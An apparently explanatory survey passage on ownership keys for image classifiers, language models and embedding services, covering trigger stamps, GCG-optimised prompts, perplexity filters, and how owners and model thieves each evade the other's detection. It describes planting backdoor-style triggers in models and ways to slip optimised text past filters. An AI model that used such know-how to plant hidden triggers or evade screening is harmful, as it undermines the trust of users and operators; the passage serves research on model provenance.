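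Customers also apply the trigger by accident. After the extra training, the CIFAR-10 model gave the target label to 19% of ordinary images saved as WEBP, about twice the rate expected by chance. JPEG compression is even closer to the trigger than WEBP is, so a customer who uploads a small picture saved at quality 90 could easily get the target label. A large photograph that the service shrinks after upload may be safer, since shrinking disturbs JPEG's 8-by-8 blocks.

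### Transformations the owner did not foresee

Research on image watermarking, a neighbouring field, gives mixed evidence on whether training against one transformation helps with another. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Shallow Watermarking*, warn that marks trained on simulated distortions are usually weak against distortions left out of training. But in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026), training against one neural compression model raised the share of correctly recovered bits by over 10% under that model and also improved resistance to a second one not used in training. Neural compressors are built much like autoencoders, so this result offers some support for using shadows.

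Keys can also survive some alteration without being trained for it. *Tracking the Copyright of Large Vision-Language Models through Parameter Learning Adversarial Images* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) optimises images that make LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that answers questions about pictures, give a fixed reply to an unusual prompt, such as "ICLR Conference" in response to "Detecting copyright". While the method adjusts the image to produce the reply, it also adjusts a copy of the model to resist giving it, to prepare the key for a thief who fine-tunes the weights.

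After fine-tuning on three tasks, the models matched 53% to 71% of these keys. Adding noise to the images lowered the match rate by 17 to 28 points, and blurring them lowered it by 8 to 18. The lowest rate was 31%, which would still be strong evidence because an unrelated model would be very unlikely to mention a conference. The owner could probably raise these rates by including noise and blur in the optimisation, as Li and Wang did with autoencoders.

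A host could also clean its queries with a diffusion model, which is a stronger filter. The closest evidence on whether keys would survive this comes from *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models* (2026), where a trigger optimised for robustness remained highly effective after 5 and 10 denoising steps. However, that trigger is used to attack image watermarks, and it controls an image generator's autoencoder, not a classifier.

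Newer purifiers may not behave like any shadow autoencoder. TRIM, the method in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), looks for image regions that change the model's prediction when suppressed. Hiding the ship in a photograph of a ship also changes the prediction, so TRIM runs a further check on each region. It then erases the regions that fail and fills them in to match their surroundings. Optimising a stamp to survive compression does not protect it from this kind of removal.

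TRIM can miss a trigger when a stronger one in the same image dominates the prediction, since suppressing the weaker one doesn't change the prediction. An owner might exploit this by putting two stamps with the same label on each key, so that the model returns the label even if one stamp is removed. But the second stamp would make the key look less like an ordinary image and probably raise its reconstruction loss.

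## Screening key queries to language models

A key for a language model is a prompt paired with an expected reply, and papers on text models often call such pairs fingerprints. A host serving a stolen copy can screen prompts much as it would screen images. The usual test is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a small language model. This test easily detects keys that look like random characters, but it is not very effective against keys that read like normal questions. The stolen model's reply can still reveal those keys.

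### What counts as a match

An owner can create a key by training the model to answer a query with a reply it would otherwise almost never give. The owner can also search for a key after training, without changing the weights, by looking for a prompt that draws a particular reply from this model and few others.

A chatbot can word the same reply in many ways, so the owner needs a rule for what counts as a match. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) compare a strict rule, under which the response must begin with the expected reply, with a lenient one, under which a keyword from the reply can appear anywhere. They tested both on instructional fingerprints, which ask the model to decrypt a message. When the host avoided the model's most likely opening words, 80% of the keys failed under the strict rule and 38% under the lenient one. A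 report that a host blocked a fingerprint is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the match rule.

### Perplexity and reconstruction loss

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities:

perplexity(x) = exp(−(1 ÷ n) · Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens in the text x. Suppose the four tokens of a short prompt have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25. Their product is 0.0025, and the perplexity is 0.0025 to the power of −¼, or about 4.5. The model's average uncertainty per token is the same as in a choice among about 4.5 equally likely tokens. If the third token were unusual enough to have a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity would be about 25. If all four had a probability of 0.001, it would be 1,000.

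The host takes a percentile of the scores on ordinary prompts as its threshold, as with reconstruction loss. It doesn't have to train a detector, because small language models are free to download. The two scores fail on different inputs:

| | Reconstruction loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Odd keys with a low score | Simple images, such as a digit on black | Fluent questions with a secret reply, repetitive text |
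| Ordinary queries with a high score | Foliage, gravel, small print | Serial numbers, rare languages, misspelt words |
| Effect of a larger query | A small stamp adds little to the total | A few odd tokens barely change the average |

Nasery and colleagues point out that perplexity is the optimal test for one kind of key. Suppose the owner draws n tokens at random from a vocabulary of V, so that each has a probability of 1/V. The host can compare how probable the text is as language with how probable it is as a random string:

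ln(p(x) ÷ V⁻ⁿ) = n · (ln V − ln perplexity(x))

Among texts of the same length, this comparison ranks queries exactly as perplexity does. If customers' text follows the small model's probabilities, no other test of the text can catch more random strings at the same false flag rate. This isn't guaranteed for keys made in other ways. Because of the factor n, a long string is stronger evidence than a short one with the same perplexity, but a plain perplexity threshold doesn't account for length.

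### Prompts found by search

Many keys found by search come from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which people also use to find prompts that get past a chatbot's safety training. GCG starts with a string of tokens and repeatedly replaces some of them to make the target reply more likely. The search doesn't favor readable text, so the result is usually a jumble. One of the keys in Nasery and colleagues' paper mixes fragments of Russian, French, Chinese and Korean.

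A perplexity filter was tested on three schemes that use GCG. ProFLingo puts an optimised 32-token prefix in front of a common-sense question so that the model answers wrongly, for example that the Sun rises in the north. RoFL starts from random tokens, takes the model's reply as the target, and then optimises the prompt so that the model and two related fine-tuned models all give that reply. MergePrint optimises a prompt and then trains the model on it, so that the key still works after the model is merged with another.

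In these tests, the host refuses any query that scores above the threshold. Nasery and colleagues made 128 keys for each model and scored them with either GPT-2, a small model from 2019, or Llama-3.2-1B, from 2024.

| Scheme | Keys blocked, scored with GPT-2 | Keys blocked, scored with Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| ProFLingo | most | all |
| RoFL, keys for a 1-billion-parameter Llama | nearly all | all |
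| RoFL, keys for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen | about 90% | all |
| MergePrint | nearly all | all |

The better scoring model matters because the host has to block almost every key query. If GPT-2 blocks 90% of 128 RoFL keys, about 13 still return their expected replies. Those replies are random-looking text that an unrelated model would practically never produce, so 13 matches would be enough to establish ownership.

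Nasery and colleagues compared the RoFL keys with prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and found almost perfect separation. They plot the false flag rate across thresholds but don't give a number. They also found that screening barely lowered accuracy on four benchmarks, which cover following instructions, school mathematics, graduate-level science and trivia. But benchmark questions are carefully edited English, so this result is little evidence of how screening would affect a customer who pastes in an error log.

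### Trigger words in embedding services

An embedding service turns text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other software can use for search or classification. A thief in this setting doesn't have the model's weights and rebuilds the model by querying it, so owners alter the embeddings they sell in a way that a copy will learn.

EmbMarker, an early scheme, picks 20 moderately common words as triggers. When a customer's text contains them, the service shifts the text's embedding towards a secret vector. To check a suspected copy, the owner sends it texts full of trigger words and measures whether their embeddings lie unusually close to that vector. WARDEN uses several secret vectors, and EspeW alters only some of the numbers in each embedding.

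In *From Essence to Defense*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test called Detect-Sampling to find out whether a host would notice these queries. They trained a classifier based on BERT, a language model from 2018, on 10,000 ordinary sentences and 10,000 strings of random tokens. If the classifier gives a query a more than 50% probability of being abnormal, the host returns a random embedding. They did not train the classifier on real keys, but a list of trigger words resembles a random string closely enough for it to detect.

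They report the precision P, the share of flagged texts that are keys, on tests with equal numbers of keys and ordinary texts. If d is the share of keys flagged, the false flag rate is

α = d · (1 − P) ÷ P

The table uses this formula to compare EmbMarker with SemMark, a new scheme from the same paper. Each pair of numbers shows the share of keys flagged, followed by the share of ordinary texts flagged in the same test.

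| Texts | EmbMarker (keys / ordinary) | SemMark (keys / ordinary) |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 98% / 27% | 1.4% / 21% |
| News (MIND) | 98% / 12% | 12% / 8% |
| News (AGNews) | 98% / 1% | 2% / 2% |
| Emails (Enron Spam) | 98% / 68% | 62% / 60% |

EmbMarker, WARDEN and EspeW all failed verification on all four datasets with the classifier in place. The classifier would do almost no harm to the host's service on AGNews, but on the email dataset it would make the host return random embeddings to two-thirds of its honest customers. The paper reports 94.8% accuracy on the email task with Detect-Sampling running, but that figure evidently excludes the emails that were wrongly flagged. If 68% of emails had random embeddings, a program sorting them into two classes would guess on those and be right about 64% of the time overall.

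SemMark divides the space of possible embeddings into regions by meaning and marks only the embeddings in half of the regions, without using trigger words. It later compares ordinary sentences from marked and unmarked regions, so its keys are real reviews, news items and emails. On film reviews, the classifier flagged far fewer keys than ordinary texts, perhaps because the SST2 training data contain many sentence fragments. The classifier had learned to recognise random strings, which SemMark never sends, and Li and colleagues did not adapt it to SemMark.

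SemMark still passed verification on all four datasets, but its result on emails is doubtful. Verification uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which detects any difference between two distributions, in either direction. Without screening, suspect embeddings from the marked regions were 5.95 points closer to the watermark on a 100-point similarity scale, and with screening the gap shrank to 0.13 points. When the owner used 200 texts per group instead of 500, the marked regions were 1.63 points further from the watermark, yet the difference was still highly significant. A filter that flags more emails from some regions than from others could produce such a result on an innocent service. The owner should therefore require the marked regions to be closer to the watermark, and should also test an unmarked model behind a filter.

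WET, an older scheme that transforms every embedding, also passed because it needs no special queries. But its embeddings are less than 30% similar to the originals, compared with at least 94% for SemMark. WET also failed on three of the four datasets when the thief shortened the embeddings before training a copy.

### Ordinary questions as keys

Owners of chatbots can avoid the perplexity filter by training the model on ordinary-looking questions as keys, just as owners of image classifiers can use ordinary photographs. Five of the schemes that Nasery and colleagues examined do this or come close. For these keys, the researchers attacked the reply instead of running their perplexity filter. A model's confidence is usually much higher for a memorised reply than for a normal one, so when it is suspiciously high, the host steers the model to a different wording.

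The table gives the share of keys that screening blocked and the relative loss of accuracy on the four benchmarks. For all but EditMF, the expected reply could appear anywhere in the response.

| Scheme | Key | Keys blocked | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain&Hash | Uncommon question, random word as reply | 95% | under 6% |
| Perinucleus | Question, plausible but unlikely word as reply | 100% | under 5% |
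| Implicit Fingerprints | Question, fitting reply of a sentence or so | 100% | about 5% |
| FPEdit | Short phrase, short phrase as reply | about 90% | under 10% |
| EditMF | Question about an invented novel, its hero as reply | about 95% (Qwen), 70% (Llama) | very little |

EditMF did best on Llama because the owner asked each question in four wordings and counted the key if any answer contained the hero's name. This makes the check more robust but also gives an unrelated model four chances to match by luck. Against EditMF, the host compared several possible answers to the same question and suppressed the name that kept recurring, rather than relying on confidence.

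Some of these attacks may leave enough matches to identify a model even though they block most keys. Nasery and colleagues used 128 Chain&Hash keys, so blocking 95% leaves about 6 matches. If an unrelated model matches one key in 1,000, the owner needs 3 matches for 99.9% confidence. If it matches one in 100, which can happen when the expected reply is a common word, the owner needs 7. Rare words are therefore safer replies, but the model may give them conspicuously high probability.

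An owner might try to hide the keys by training the model less, so that it gives the secret replies lower probability. Nasery and colleagues warn that such keys fade more easily when someone fine-tunes the model on unrelated data. FPEdit edits specific weights instead of fine-tuning, which leaves the model less overconfident, and the host had to give up more accuracy to block fewer keys.

They make four recommendations to designers:

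- Key queries should be indistinguishable from what users normally send.
- The expected reply should not stand out in the model's output probabilities.
- Verification should not depend on the model repeating a memorised reply exactly.
- Keys should be independent of each other, and prompting the model should not reveal them.

The scheme in their study closest to the third recommendation biases answers on one subject, such as medicine, towards certain word pairs. The keys are ordinary medical questions, so an input filter finds nothing unusual in them. The host in this test instead estimated which word pairs the model favoured and suppressed them. After that, 65% of the keys no longer gave a significant result, and the model lost 8% of its accuracy. An owner who combined many answers could probably still detect the bias. All of these tests used chat models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters,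 and none covered models that use tools or reason at length before answering.

### Hiding optimised text among ordinary words

Nasery and colleagues argue that GCG prompts can't be natural without losing their effect. But an owner can hide odd tokens from a filter that averages over the whole query. Suppose a key has 20 optimised tokens with a perplexity of 5,000. If the owner surrounds them with 200 tokens of ordinary text with a perplexity of 20, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 33.

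SRAF puts its prompts inside Markdown tables, which use vertical bars and dashes to lay out text. A language model predicts this markup almost perfectly once the pattern is clear. If the same 20 tokens share a prompt with 60 markup tokens that each have a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is only about 9, which might be suspiciously low. A filter adapted to this design would remove the markup and score only the text in the cells.

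A host can also score short windows of text instead of the whole query. In the first example, a 20-token window over the optimised tokens has a perplexity of 5,000. To defeat this, the owner has to scatter the optimised tokens. If every tenth token is optimised and the rest remain as predictable as before, each 20-token window contains two optimised tokens and has a perplexity of about 35. In practice, the scattered tokens would also make the surrounding words harder to predict.

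Wu, Bai and colleagues tested scattering of this kind in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026). Their keys are multiple-choice questions with an optimised prefix that makes the protected model choose a letter that would normally be very unlikely. They split the prefix into four or eight groups and inserted these at different places in the question. Both versions had lower perplexity than the original prefix, over the whole query and over windows, and verified ownership better than ZeroPrint, a rival scheme whose queries are normal text.

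This test is partly adapted because it measures windows as well as whole prompts. But Wu and colleagues plot perplexity against how well the keys identify a model, so an owner can't learn from the plot how many keys a host would block at a given rate of false flags. A host that knows the design could look for stray fragments in multiple-choice questions or delete the least predictable tokens from every query.

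For text, the closest equivalent of reconstructing an image is to have a small model reword the prompt. Wu and colleagues tried this with three models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters. Every scheme that depends on a particular prompt became less reliable, although their own scheme held up best. A host that reworded only flagged queries would leave most customers unaffected, but if a flagged query contained code, rewording it might leave the code invalid.

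A host could also collect the prompts it flags and fine-tune the model to stop giving the expected replies. When half of the keys leaked, the model stopped matching them after enough training. It still matched at least 70% of the unleaked keys when the prefix was in four groups, and at least 80% when it was in eight. Holding some keys back therefore protects an owner fairly well against this attack.

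Unrelated models can match multiple-choice keys by chance. Wu and colleagues use 20 keys, each with four possible letters. If an unrelated model has a 1 in 4 chance of matching each key, the owner needs 12 matches for 99.9% confidence. An unmodified copy of Mistral-7B, one of the four models they protected, matched 12 of the 20 keys (60%). Fine-tuned and otherwise modified versions of it averaged 43%, which is below that threshold. On average, unrelated models matched between 10% and 31% of the keys, depending on which model the keys protected, so the owner has to measure the chance rate for each protected model.

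The same problem affects their test on a commercial API. The protected Llama model matched 29% of the keys, and three unrelated models matched between 0% and 12%. These scores separate the protected model from the others perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but 29% is barely above the 25% expected from random guessing among four letters.

### Mixing languages

Keys made of ordinary English phrases have a different drawback, since customers can trigger them by accident. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Construction-Driven Injection*, cite a study in which such phrases triggered the secret reply about 60% of the time when they came at the end of another sentence. Random strings avoid this problem but have high perplexity. Cui and colleagues try to avoid both problems with keys that mix languages.

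They start with a sentence in one of 12 languages, including Bengali, Thai and Swedish, replace some of its nouns with words from another language, and borrow a little of that language's grammar. Every word is real, so the text remains fairly predictable. They then place the mixed phrase inside a question written mostly in one language. There are 132 keys, 11 for each of the 12 languages.

| Text | Average perplexity |
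|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 89 |
| Mixed-language keys | 96 |
| Natural-language keys | 153 |
| Random-token keys | 1,302 |

No mixed-language key scored above 102, so a threshold low enough to catch them would probably catch a large share of ordinary prompts too. But this comparison does not apply a filter, and the scores come from the protected model before the owner added the keys. A host using a small model trained mainly on English might get quite different scores for Bengali.

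Cui and colleagues also tested a screen aimed more directly at their design. Two off-the-shelf programs classified the language of each query, and the host flagged any that looked mixed or was in an unexpected language. On average, the screen flagged 37% of the mixed-language phrases on their own, but only 4.1% of the finished keys, which place those phrases inside a question. It also flagged 3.1% of natural questions, so the finished keys hardly stood out. A more closely adapted screen would identify the language of each word separately, but it would also flag the many honest customers who mix languages.

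The models learned between 93% and 99.5% of the keys, depending on their size and family. For the largest model, with 9 billion parameters, the match rate was 88% after general fine-tuning but only 17% after 40% of the weights were removed. Cui and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning does little damage because it mostly uses English or Chinese text and rarely changes what the model has learned about the keys' languages. Their measurements on a smaller model are consistent with this, since fine-tuning affected the tokens in mixed-language keys about 24 times less than those in English keys.

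### False flags from code, rare languages and typing errors

Perplexity is high for any text to which the small model assigns a low probability, and much of that text comes from honest customers. A spelling mistake can raise the score of a short question. Suppose a ten-token question has a perplexity of 30 and the customer mistypes one word. If the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) breaks the misspelling into three fragments, and the model assigns each a probability of 1 in 5,000, the perplexity rises to about 108. In a 100-token prompt, the same mistake raises it only to about 35.

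Program code can have high or low perplexity. Indentation, brackets and repeated names are easy to predict, but pasted logs contain identifiers that are effectively random. A Git commit identifier, which labels a saved change, has 40 characters with 16 possible values each. If the tokenizer splits it into pairs, each pair has 256 equally likely values, and no language model can average a perplexity below 256 on such identifiers.

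Queries in a language that the scoring model was barely trained on are likely to nearly all score high. The host could use a multilingual scoring model or a separate threshold for each language, but setting a threshold for a rare language requires a sample of ordinary queries in that language.

The best measurements of such errors come from Li and colleagues' classifier. It doesn't use perplexity, but it also tries to tell normal text from random tokens. They tested texts of different lengths, and their EmbMarker results imply these false flag rates:

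| Length in tokens | Film reviews | News (AGNews) | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 38% | 83% | 62% |
| 11 to 20 | 9% | 54% | 63% |
| 21 to 30 | 5% | 1% | 74% |
| 31 to 40 | 3% | 1% | 61% |
| 41 to 50 | 3% | 3% | 65% |

Short texts account for most of the false flags on reviews and news, but the false flag rate for emails is above 60% at every length. Li and colleagues blame short texts here too, saying that spam often contains only a few tokens, but a likelier cause is the emails' content, such as addresses, numbers and scraps of forwarded headers. The classifier learned what normal text looks like from a general collection of written and spoken English, so a host would probably get fewer false flags by training it on its own customers' messages.

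How unusual a key query can be without being flagged depends on the service. A host that refuses flagged queries can set a strict threshold if its customers send polished English paragraphs, but not if they are programmers pasting logs. An owner should compare the keys with prompts of the same length that a thief's customers would be likely to send, including code, misspelled text and every language the service accepts. The comparison needs at least two scoring models, one of them multilingual, and should score short windows of text as well as whole prompts. For keys trained into the model, the owner should also check whether the model assigns much higher probability to its replies to them than to its replies to ordinary questions.
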